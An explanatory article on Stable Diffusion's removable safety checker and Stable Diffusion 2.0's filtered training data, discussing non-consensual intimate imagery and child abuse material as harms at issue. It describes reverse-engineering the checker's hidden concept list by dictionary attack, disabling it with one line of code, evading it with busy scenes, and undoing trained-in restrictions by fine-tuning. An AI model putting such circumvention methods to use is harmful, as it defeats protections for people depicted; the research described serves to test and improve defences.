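# Safety Checkers and Trained-In Restrictions in Open Image Generation Models

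## What is an open image model, and where can a restriction be placed in it?

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. CompVis, a computer vision group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, developed it with the companies Runway and Stability AI. On 22 August 2022 they published its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. This made it an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released that April, also generated pictures from prompts, but people could use it only through OpenAI's servers. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote of Stable Diffusion's developers that "they released the whole thing" when he contrasted the two models in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

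Stable Diffusion's developers knew that its training images included pornography. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the document that accompanies the weights, mentions the adult material and calls for additional safety mechanisms before any use in a product. The model shipped with a safety checker, a separate classifier that inspects each finished image and withholds it if it scores as explicit. Users could switch it off by editing a few lines of code. Developers then turned to trained-in restrictions, which lie in the weights themselves. Some removed sexual images from the data before training a new model (training-data filtering). Others altered the weights of a finished model until it no longer produced a chosen concept (concept erasure). A recurring question is which of these restrictions still work when the user controls the machine.

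### How the model makes an image

The three networks in Stable Diffusion are a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed the design mainly to save computing power. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for people to notice.

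The autoencoder deals with this by compressing images. Its encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers called a latent, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers at each position, which reduces a 512 by 512 pixel colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

The denoiser works only on latents. During training, a program takes the latent of a training image, adds random noise to it, and has the denoiser estimate what noise went in. The training then adjusts the weights to make this error small:

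$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise the program added, z_t is the noisy latent, t is the step (a higher t means more noise), and τ(y) is the caption after the text encoder has turned it into numbers. ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The loss L is the average squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise, over all images, noise samples and steps.

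To make a new picture, the model runs this process backwards, starting from pure noise. The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoiser estimates the noise in the latent, a sampling program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats; CompVis used 50 steps in its evaluations. The denoiser uses the prompt through cross-attention, which lets each position in the latent draw on the parts of the prompt most relevant to it. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent to pixels in a single pass. A classifier that inspects pixels can therefore act only after the model has made the picture.

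The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). In each batch, training moved the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart, so the closeness of two vectors measures how well a text fits an image. CompVis kept the text encoder's weights fixed and trained the denoiser to use its output.

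Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that developers usually train only the denoiser from scratch and reuse the other two networks, because the denoiser learns to map text to images. Filtering the denoiser's training data therefore does not change what the reused text encoder learned from its own training data.

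### What a download allows

A hosted service runs the model on the operator's computers, so the operator can check each prompt and decide which images reach the user. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards OpenAI used for DALL-E 2. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and filtered the finished images. It also required registration, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system after launch. Researchers still got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of anyone using DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

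Hosting a model lets the operator control how it is used, but the operator has to exercise that control. In late December 2025, people used the image editing feature of Grok, a hosted system from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized pictures of others without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures showing a peak of up to 7,751 such images an hour.

A developer can offer the same model both as a hosted service and as a download. Stability AI's post *Stable Diffusion Public Release* directed users to the company's hosted site, DreamStudio, and also linked to the weights. It put the memory requirement at 6.9 gigabytes, which a gaming computer could meet. Anyone who downloaded the model could run it offline, without anyone else seeing the prompts, and could rewrite any part of the surrounding program. The developers could not take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in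 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI language models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, because copies are on machines it does not control.

A download also allows fine-tuning, the further training of a released model on a smaller set of new images. A user who wants better pictures of livestock, to take an example from Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, can fine-tune on photographs of cows. In its plain form this changes all the weights and produces a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, which they developed for language models and which image makers later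 adopted. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and learn only a correction to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the correction needs only 8,000. For the language model GPT-3, this cut the file stored for each adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who has the original model can add such a file to it, subtract it, or swap it for another.

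People call these small files LoRAs, after the method, and trade them freely. According to model descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues examined, making a LoRA that depicts a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. They counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, and 80 per cent of those were LoRAs. Once one person with some skill has trained a LoRA, thousands of people without that skill can use it.

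### The harms at issue

Non-consensual intimate imagery is one of the two kinds of image that dominate the debate about restrictions. It means sexual or nude images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model must be able to depict both sexual content and an identifiable individual to produce it. The targets are overwhelmingly women, who were the subjects of 96 per cent of the roughly 2,000 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely.

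AI-generated child sexual abuse material means sexually explicit images of minors made with a generative model. United States law defines a minor as anyone under 18. Creţu and colleagues note that laws around the world already criminalize photographic images of this kind that show a real child's likeness, but countries differ in how they treat drawings and other fictional depictions.

Neither category is the same as pornography. Sexual images of invented or consenting adults are legal in many places, and many people use open models to make them. When Hawkins and colleagues sorted 10,991 variants of Stable Diffusion, chiefly by name and description, 411 advertised sexual content, 810 depicted an identifiable person, and 127 did both. The overlap is probably larger, since uploaders have reason to hide a purpose that the websites forbid. Even so, the count shows two groups of models that a ban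 on nudity would not distinguish.

The distinction is difficult for any technical safeguard to enforce, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A classifier or a data filter has to target something visible instead, such as nudity, a famous face or a child, and will therefore also catch lawful images. The developers' own rules were imprecise about consent in 2022. The misuse list in CompVis's model card forbids impersonating people without their consent, but its line on sexual content concerns the consent of "the people who might see it", not of the people shown.

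### Six places for a restriction

A developer can restrict a model through its **training data**. If the developer removes sexual images before training, the model has little chance to learn what they look like, and there is no separate filter for the user to turn off. Undoing the restriction requires training the model further on the kind of images it missed, which takes a collection of those images, a graphics card and some knowledge of fine-tuning. If one person does this and shares the resulting file, others can use it without repeating the work.

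The developer can also change the **weights** after training. Concept erasure, for example, retrains or edits the denoiser so that prompts for the unwanted concept produce something else. Anyone with the weights can train the model in the opposite direction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other ways to tamper with a model besides fine-tuning, including pruning and merging with other models, and concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of methods. If the developer has already published an unrestricted version, users can keep using that one.

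A restriction can be placed in the **sampling procedure**, the program that calls the denoiser at each step to produce the image from the weights. This program commonly runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplifies the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. A developer can add a term that also steers each step away from nudity, without changing the weights. A user who has the program can delete the term or set its strength to zero, which requires no training.

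Filters in the **code around the model**, including the safety checker, are just as easy to remove. In the published files of version 1.4, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the checker has its own folder, separate from those of the text encoder, the denoiser and the autoencoder, which all work without it. Kamachee and colleagues describe removing the filter with a single line of code that sets it to "None". At the release, Stability AI told users that they could readily adjust the classifier's parameters.

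A **hosting service** can keep all of these measures in force, because only its operator can change the files it runs. Users can try to word their prompts to get past the filters, and if the weights are public, they can also run the model themselves. Websites that distribute models have less control, since they can refuse or delete a file but can't remove copies that people have already saved.

Finally, a restriction can be placed in the **licence**, which binds the people who use the model but leaves the software unchanged. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence of the first Stable Diffusion, forbids unlawful uses, harassment and the exploitation of minors, though it has no clause on sexual content as such. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on these terms too. A user can get round the licence by ignoring it. Its seventh paragraph reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely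 or otherwise", but an offline copy cannot be reached remotely. Commentary on the parent licence, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, defends such terms as a deterrent but concedes that they might not be enough for openly released models. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that lawyers cost money and that a suit may yield little more than a promise to stop. The terms are probably a stronger deterrent to a company with a reputation and assets to lose than to an anonymous user.

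On the user's own machine, then, every one of the six can fail, and what separates them is the effort that failure takes. Creţu and colleagues offer a way to measure it. Let t₁ be the time an attacker needs to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one image, and Q the number of attempts before success becomes likely. The model is secure against that attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q \geq t_{max}$$

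where t_max is some period longer than anyone would persist, perhaps 20 years. Suppose a restriction is good enough that only one prompt in a hundred gets past it. An attacker then needs 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, and at five seconds each that is about 25 minutes. On a hosted service the operator could notice the attempts and close the account. At home nobody is watching, and the attacker can also skip the wait by fine-tuning, which Creţu and colleagues put at under an hour on a small graphics card. To secure an open-weight model, they argue, a developer would have to make adaptation about as laborious as training a new model from scratch.

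Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make harmful fine-tuning laborious. How much this helps depends on who is trying to remove the safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, and treats only the highly motivated few as a concern.

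## How did Stable Diffusion's safety checker work, and why could users remove it?

The safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.4 examines the finished picture but not the prompt. It uses CLIP to turn the picture into a vector, then compares that vector with 17 stored ones that represent sexual concepts. If it is too close to any of them, the checker replaces the picture with a black rectangle.

The developers published the checker's code in August 2022 without describing what it blocked. That autumn, Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out the checker's rules from the code and then tried to get explicit pictures past it (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). Most of what outsiders know about the checker's design comes from their paper. Later researchers have mainly measured how often it errs.

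### The calculation

The checker uses the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, whose image encoder turns a picture into a vector of 768 numbers. Each of the 17 stored vectors also has 768 numbers and is the output of CLIP's text encoder for a short English phrase, such as "nude". CLIP's training moved the vectors for images and matching texts closer together, so a picture of a nude person should be closer to the vector for "nude" than a picture of a lighthouse is.

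The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

Here v is the picture's vector and c_i is the vector for concept i. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, θ_i, between 0.18 and 0.22. These thresholds are well below the maximum of 1 because CLIP's vectors for a picture and a phrase are seldom very close together, even when the two match.

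Three more stored vectors represent what the code calls "special care" concepts. Closeness to one of these doesn't block a picture by itself, but it makes the main test stricter. The checker adds 0.01 to all 17 scores, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. It blacks out the picture if, for at least one of the 17 concepts,

$$s_i - \theta_i + a > 0$$

where a is 0.01 for a picture that exceeds the threshold of a special care concept, and 0 for any other picture.

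Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. The score is 0.195 − 0.20 = −0.005, which is negative, so the picture passes. If the picture is also close to a special care concept, the score rises to 0.005 and the user gets a black rectangle.

The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper reverses this adjustment. It sets a to 0 for pictures near a special care concept and to 0.01 for all others, which would make the filter more lenient where it should be stricter. This must be a mistake, since it contradicts the paper's main text and the program itself. In Hugging Face's *safety checker*, a copy of the original file from the company's Diffusers library for running image models, the adjustment starts at 0 and rises to 0.01 only after a picture matches a special care concept. Boykis reprints the same lines in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion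 safety filter*. According to a comment beside them, raising the starting value makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless pictures.

### What was on the list

The developers published the 17 concepts only as vectors of 768 numbers, which can't be read as phrases. But anyone can guess a phrase, run it through the same text encoder and check whether the result matches. Rando and colleagues did this with a dictionary attack, a method that computer security researchers use to recover weak passwords. Their dictionary combined the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of obscenities, the names of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. They used near misses to guess phrases of more than one word by hand.

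Running the whole dictionary took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent. The run helped the researchers recover 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and come close on the other two. After they published, someone pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in an online repository of LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training images. The list confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases.

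All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, not violence, and when Rando and colleagues generated pictures of killings and injuries, the checker did not block them. It also had no test for real people, so it covered non-consensual intimate imagery only as far as it covered nudity in general. It treated a nude picture of an identifiable woman the same as one of a person who doesn't exist, and it didn't flag a degrading picture of her with her clothes on.

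The special care concepts are "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". Their effect is small, since 0.01 is about a twentieth of a typical threshold. One of the 17 main concepts also concerned children. It was "naked child", which Rando and colleagues had first guessed to be "naked person", and it has the highest threshold on the list, 0.22. CLIP may give some phrases higher scores than others regardless of the image, so the high threshold doesn't prove that the checker was laxer about this concept. The developers never explained how they chose the thresholds, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this one was deliberate. Rando and colleagues also found no explanation for why LAION's list had five special care concepts while Stable Diffusion used three.

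### Why the developers hid the list

When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the developers, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had concealed the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a contributor, natolambert, proposed text for the model's documentation that gave a different reason. It said that hiding the concepts would make reverse-engineering the filter less likely.

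Rando and colleagues accepted the concern about exposure as valid but thought secrecy did more harm. Someone building an app on Stable Diffusion needed to know that the filter didn't check for violence so they could add one that did. Secrecy also allows censorship, because users can't tell whether an unlabelled vector represents pornography or a political subject. The researchers cited an old rule of computer security, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret, and asked developers to publish their filters' known weaknesses, as software makers do.

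Their case seems stronger. The developers could have written that the filter covered only nudity, which would have warned app builders without showing anyone an obscene word. Secrecy didn't prevent reverse engineering either, since people worked out the concepts within weeks. And a user at home who wanted explicit pictures didn't need the list, because switching the checker off was easier than evading it.

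### Misses and false alarms

The checker blocks many plain requests for nudity but does worse when the explicit part is one element of a busy picture. One of Rando and colleagues' prompts for such a scene got past it about half the time. This happens because CLIP produces a single vector for the whole picture, and each unrelated detail moves that vector further from the vector of any one concept.

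In a simplified model of this effect, a picture contains n unrelated things, and its vector is the sum of n vectors of equal length, one for each thing, all at right angles to each other. If only one thing matches a concept, the similarity falls to 1/√n of what it would be for that thing alone. An explicit figure that scores 0.30 by itself would score 0.15 as one of four things, which is below every threshold on the list. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of each picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

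The checker also blocked harmless images because of accidental associations in CLIP. Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. When they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP places pictures of Trump near the phrase "nsfw" (not safe for work), presumably because of the captions it learned from. The checker blocked some abstract images too, and Boykis got a black rectangle when she tried to make a picture of dolphins.

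### Later measurements

These examples show what kinds of mistakes the checker makes but not how often it makes them. Several research groups have since compared its results with human labels. Their figures differ widely, mostly because the groups counted different things as unsafe.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest test of the checker at its intended task, detecting sexual images. The paper uses about 10,000 hand-labelled images in 11 categories, some from the web and some from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. It gives each classifier an F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier makes no errors and falls with missed images or false alarms. On sexual images the checker scored 0.785. GPT-4V, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.847, and the other five classifiers that covered this category scored between 0.624 and 0.780. The checker's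 result was respectable for a free program on a home computer, given that GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and 20 dollars to sort a thousand images.

The checker scored higher, though, on images from the web (0.833) than on the AI-generated images it was meant for (0.727). On the latter, which came from Lexica, four of the other six classifiers beat it. Among the sexual images that the checker and two similar classifiers misclassified, Qu and colleagues found many generated pictures in an artistic style and many grids of four or nine smaller pictures. The errors on grids fit the single-vector explanation, since an explicit panel is only a fraction of the whole image. The human labels are also uncertain, because agreement among the three annotators was only moderate, and Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether nudity in an artistic style is unsafe.

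*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that the checker correctly classified 80.22 per cent of 1,992 images from three versions of Stable Diffusion, against 74.30 per cent for a rival classifier. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when most images are safe. In this set 1,697 were safe, so a program that approved every image would have been right 85 per cent of the time while catching no unsafe ones.

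The checker did much worse in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a public competition to find prompts that seemed innocent but produced unsafe pictures from DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. It flagged only 40 per cent of the pictures that professional raters considered unsafe. It raised few false alarms, on 1.3 per cent of all images, or about one in 23 of the safe ones.

Quaye and colleagues point out that the checker was bound to miss violence and stereotypes, which it doesn't cover. It must also have missed many sexual pictures, because at least two raters described 805 of the roughly 1,500 pictures as sexually explicit, and the checker flagged about 440 in total. The competition was a hard test because participants went looking for failures and the models they used already had some filtering, which may have removed the easiest cases before anyone could submit them.

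In the most recent comparison, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that the checker agreed with human labels on 59.0 per cent of 400 generated images, while two other classifiers reached 73.5 and 89.2 per cent. The paper's definition of unsafe included violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, so the gap reflects the checker's narrow list of concepts as well as its mistakes. The result is weak evidence of how well the checker recognises nudity.

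These tests show that the checker was usable for detecting nudity, though it missed some, and that it did not guard against anything else. A better classifier would have made fewer mistakes, but users could have removed it in the same way.

### Three days before the release

The safety checker arrived after the model's weights had leaked. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI announced in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that researchers could request access to the model. The company was already running a trial in which more than 10,000 testers made 1.7 million images a day. The licence barred researchers from sharing the weights, but the weights leaked. ActuIA, a trade publication, reported that 4chan users were making nude images with them before the public release.

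Rando and colleagues traced the checker to a code change made three days before the public release on 22 August. Hugging Face's record of the version 1.4 files shows that a contributor added the checker's weights on 20 August. Releasing a model in stages is supposed to give researchers time to find its flaws before everyone has it, but for most of the 12 days between the release to researchers and the public release, they had no checker to examine.

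*Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'* (Esser) added the safety checker to the official image generation script without changing the denoiser, text encoder or decoder. Patrick von Platen, who co-wrote the Diffusers library, contributed the new step, and Patrick Esser, one of the model's developers, merged it. Previously, the script ran the denoiser, used the decoder to turn the latent into pixels, and saved the result. After the change, it passed the pixels through the checker before saving them. The first version of the new step also swapped the height and width of every picture, but this error was gone by the time of the release.

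In the release version described in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), the script replaced a blocked picture with a stock image. It also added an invisible watermark to each picture so that viewers could identify it as machine-made. Like the checker, the watermark was applied after generation, and a user could leave it out just as easily. The documentation claimed only that the checker would "reduce the probability of explicit outputs".

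### Why removal costs nothing

A program that skips the safety check saves the pictures it would otherwise have replaced. Skipping the check doesn't make the pictures worse, because no part of the model depends on the checker's result.

Many users had no safety checker to remove. Boykis distinguishes the model as run by Hugging Face's library, which applies the filter, from the weights that people download to run on their own hardware, which don't include it. The developer of a program that loads those weights decides whether it calls a checker. If it doesn't, everyone who installs the program gets an unfiltered model without editing anything.

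Users can skip any check of this kind on a home computer, because they decide which programs run. Those who want explicit pictures have a reason to skip it and lose nothing by doing so, so the check will mostly run for people who don't mind it. A better classifier doesn't change this, because users can skip it just as easily. Moving the check to the start of the process doesn't help either. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter that reads the prompt instead of the picture, and reported better detection than existing filters. On the user's own machine, it is still a separate program that the user can leave out.

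Stability AI's release post described the checker in much the same way, saying that the classifier would remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user". On that description, the checker protects the user but not the person depicted, whose wishes matter most in the case of non-consensual intimate imagery.

Even a removable checker may have deterred some people who would make an explicit picture on impulse, because they wouldn't bother to look up how to disable it or wouldn't know that they could. Nobody seems to have measured how many users left the checker on, or how many of those would otherwise have made something harmful. The model's later use suggests that the checker was a weak obstacle. Kamachee and colleagues note that the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which was released with this checker, became the dominant choice for making non-consensual intimate imagery with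 AI. That shows that the checker failed to stop many determined people, though it doesn't show how many casual users it deterred.

False alarms further weaken the default by giving people with no interest in explicit pictures a reason to turn the checker off. In the forum thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user describes disabling the checker after requesting a picture of a toy cat flying a plane and having one of the results flagged. A removable filter has to be accurate enough that people who are happy to have it leave it on. Because some people remove the checker over false alarms, its absence is weak evidence of bad intent.

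### What a removable filter is still good for

The checker is most clearly useful for preventing accidents. The prompts in Quaye and colleagues' competition show that innocent-looking wording can produce sexual pictures, and Rando and colleagues mention that children were among the model's early users. A parent, a teacher or someone working in an open-plan office has no wish to defeat the filter, so it doesn't matter to them that they could, only how often it misses. Qu and colleagues' results on sexual images are a better guide to that than tests in which people set out to find failures.

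When the checker blocks a picture, the Diffusers library displays a warning about possible explicit content and a suggestion to try again with a different prompt or random seed. This is sensible advice for someone whose harmless request, such as one for dolphins, was blocked by mistake, but it also encourages someone who wants nudity to keep trying.

The checker's other use is as a ready-made filter for websites, where visitors can't switch it off. Some operators want one. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to add the checker to a later version of the model whose settings didn't include one. The reply explained how to load the original checker separately. Late in 2024, El Khader and colleagues wrote that most diffusion models still relied on the filter in the Diffusers library, and that they knew of no other open filter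 designed for such models.

The checker's gaps matter more when an operator runs it on a server than when someone runs it at home, because on a server it actually limits what people can make. It doesn't block violent images or clothed images of real people, and it misses some nudity. Rando and colleagues judged it unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. The missing documentation did the most harm here, because an operator who knew only that the model came with a "safety classifier" could easily have assumed that it covered more.

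Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably do much more than any output filter to prevent misuse by users who don't want a filter. Stability AI took that approach with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022.

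## What happened when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022, three months after the first version. The company had used a classifier to remove sexual images from the training data, then trained a new denoiser from scratch. This built the restriction into the weights, so users could not remove it by editing a line of code. Users complained the same day, and Stability AI loosened the filter two weeks later. People who make sexual images mostly stayed with other versions of the model. But 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the filter.

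### How the filter chose images

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. LAION had also built a detector that scores how likely a picture is to be pornographic or sexualized. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, the documentation for a data-cleaning tool that uses the same detector, describes it as a small neural network that converts CLIP's vector for a picture into a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). LAION trained the detector on example images, whereas the safety checker compared CLIP's vectors with stored phrases.

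According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers set the cut-off at 0.1, which they called "conservative". If the score is read as a probability, the filter discarded even pictures with about a 90% chance of being safe. They also required a minimum score from another program, which rates how attractive a picture is.

A strict cut-off catches more explicit pictures and also throws away more harmless ones. Let π be the share of explicit pictures in the data, h the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless pictures that it discards by mistake. The harmless fraction of everything discarded is then

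$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi h + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

Lowering the cut-off catches more explicit images but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Because most pictures on the web are harmless, even a small false-positive rate removes many of them. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that an earlier LAION classifier caught 96.45 per cent of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96 per cent of safe ones. If 3 per cent of the pictures were explicit, a filter with those rates would discard about 106 out of every 1,000, of which 77 would be harmless. The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the detector Stability AI used may have had quite different rates at a cut-off of 0.1.

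Some subjects are more prone to these mistakes than others. A photograph of a mountain should score close to 0 because it has little in common with pornography. A picture of a swimmer, a dancer or someone with bare shoulders has more in common with it and is more likely to get a middling score, which a cut-off of 0.1 would exclude. Stability AI's announcements and model card include no count of the discarded images, but two weeks after the release the company admitted, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It said that 2.0 had become better at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

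The detector also scores only the picture, not the caption, and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found that filtering on this score alone leaves hateful captions in the data. Because the detector targeted sexual content, it gave Stability AI no way to remove violent images, and it was not meant to remove images of clothed children or clothed famous people.

Changing the cut-off for the training data means training the model again, whereas anyone can change a threshold in the safety checker in seconds. The developers trained the base model for 1.4 million steps of 2,048 images each, or about 2.9 billion images counting repeats.

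### "Get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw"

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, explained the filter on Discord. The Verge Today's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes him as writing "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", and then that one or the other had to go. He worried that a model able to draw both children and sexual content could combine them into child sexual abuse material. Whether models combine concepts in this way is an empirical question, but if they do, removing either one should help. Stability AI chose to filter out sexual content and keep images of children in the training data.

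Mostaque's argument depends on the model being open, since the operator of a hosted service can train on both kinds of image and refuse prompts that combine them. He didn't mention sexual images of real adults made without their consent, though the filter affects those too.

He also told users that they could put the missing material back by fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he compared the model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings. He said that removing something from a trained model is difficult and adding it is much easier. This is in tension with his reason for the filter, because a user who fine-tunes 2.0 on pornography ends up with a model trained on both images of children and sexual content. The filter could only ensure that Stability AI didn't release such a model itself. Mostaque replied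 to critics that none of them could explain why publishing a model with both would make sense.

### A release without a checker

Version 2.0 did not use the safety checker by default. The model's Hugging Face page, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2*, records a change named "disable safety checker" to the file that lists which components the Diffusers library should load. On the day of the release, Patrick von Platen, who had contributed the checker to the first version's script, merged another change, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (2022). Version 2.1 also came without the checker, which is why samulik asked how to add it.

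The other ways of running the model also lacked a safety checker. The instructions that Rombach and colleagues published with the code describe a script that adds an invisible watermark to each picture, but they don't mention a checker. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-inpainting*, a customer page for the version that repaints part of a picture, warns that the model doesn't check its output and recommends Microsoft's own filtering service.

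Stable Diffusion 2.0 confused some people who wanted a filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a forum thread run by the teaching group fast.ai, the owner of a Twitter bot that posted generated pictures noticed that the safety checker seemed to be off and could find no instructions for adding it. Another member had thought that 2.0 was safe by design. The bot's owner tested this, found it "trivial" to produce explicit pictures, and copied the checker over from version 1.5.

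Stability AI could have kept a safety checker alongside the filtered training data at almost no extra cost, and the bot's owner would then have had a filter from the start. The developers themselves did not regard the filtered data as sufficient. Rombach and colleagues warned that, despite the efforts to reduce explicit material, nobody should put the weights into a product "without additional safety mechanisms".

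### Two changes, one protest

One Reddit user wrote, "They have nerfed the model," using gaming slang for weakening something. Others said that removing nudity was censorship and that the choice belonged to the user. The Decoder reports that Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes sexual images, planned to raise money for its own unrestricted models. Many of the angriest complaints were about other changes. Users had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter, to their prompts to get dramatic pictures in his style, but his name no longer worked in 2.0. Photorealistic pictures of celebrities had also become harder to make.

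Many users concluded that Stability AI had deleted the artists from the training data. Mostaque told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here" and attributed the change to the text encoder. Version 1 used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2.0 used one from OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained with Stability AI's support. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credited the new encoder with greatly improving picture quality. According to Mostaque, OpenAI's private training data had contained many celebrities and artists, unlike LAION's.

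This explanation fits how the model works, because the denoiser receives the prompt only as the encoder's vectors. If the encoder was trained on many captioned paintings by Greg Rutkowski, its vectors for his name carry information about his style, which the denoiser can use. If the encoder was trained on few of them, the denoiser has to learn the connection between name and style from its own training pictures, and too few of their captions may mention him. His name in a prompt can therefore have little effect on the image even if all his paintings are still in the data.

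The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* agrees with Mostaque that the paintings stayed in the data, but claims that Stability AI removed famous modern artists' names from the captions, along with most celebrity images. Mostaque's version seems likelier, because the model card describes filters for explicit material and attractiveness but none for names. But he had reason to be careful about what he said, since artists were objecting to the use of their work. He didn't answer when The Verge's reporter asked whether the changes were meant to prevent lawsuits, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that they were.

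The data filter therefore explains the loss of nudity. The encoder is the best explanation for the loss of artists' styles, because a pornography filter is unlikely to have removed many pictures of castles and dragons. The cause is less clear for celebrities. The encoder recognized fewer of their names, but the filter had also reduced the number of photographs of people, and either change could have made their likenesses worse.

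Version 2.0 still produced some nudity despite the filter. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested it on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and ran the results through a nudity detector. The finding is compatible with the complaints, since a model that occasionally produces nudity can still be useless to someone who wants pornography.

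### The retreat in version 2.1

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022. The company wrote that it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive so that it would discard fewer harmless pictures. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the developers trained the larger 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps with the old cut-off of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a much higher cut-off of 0.98. The smaller model got 220,000 extra steps at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

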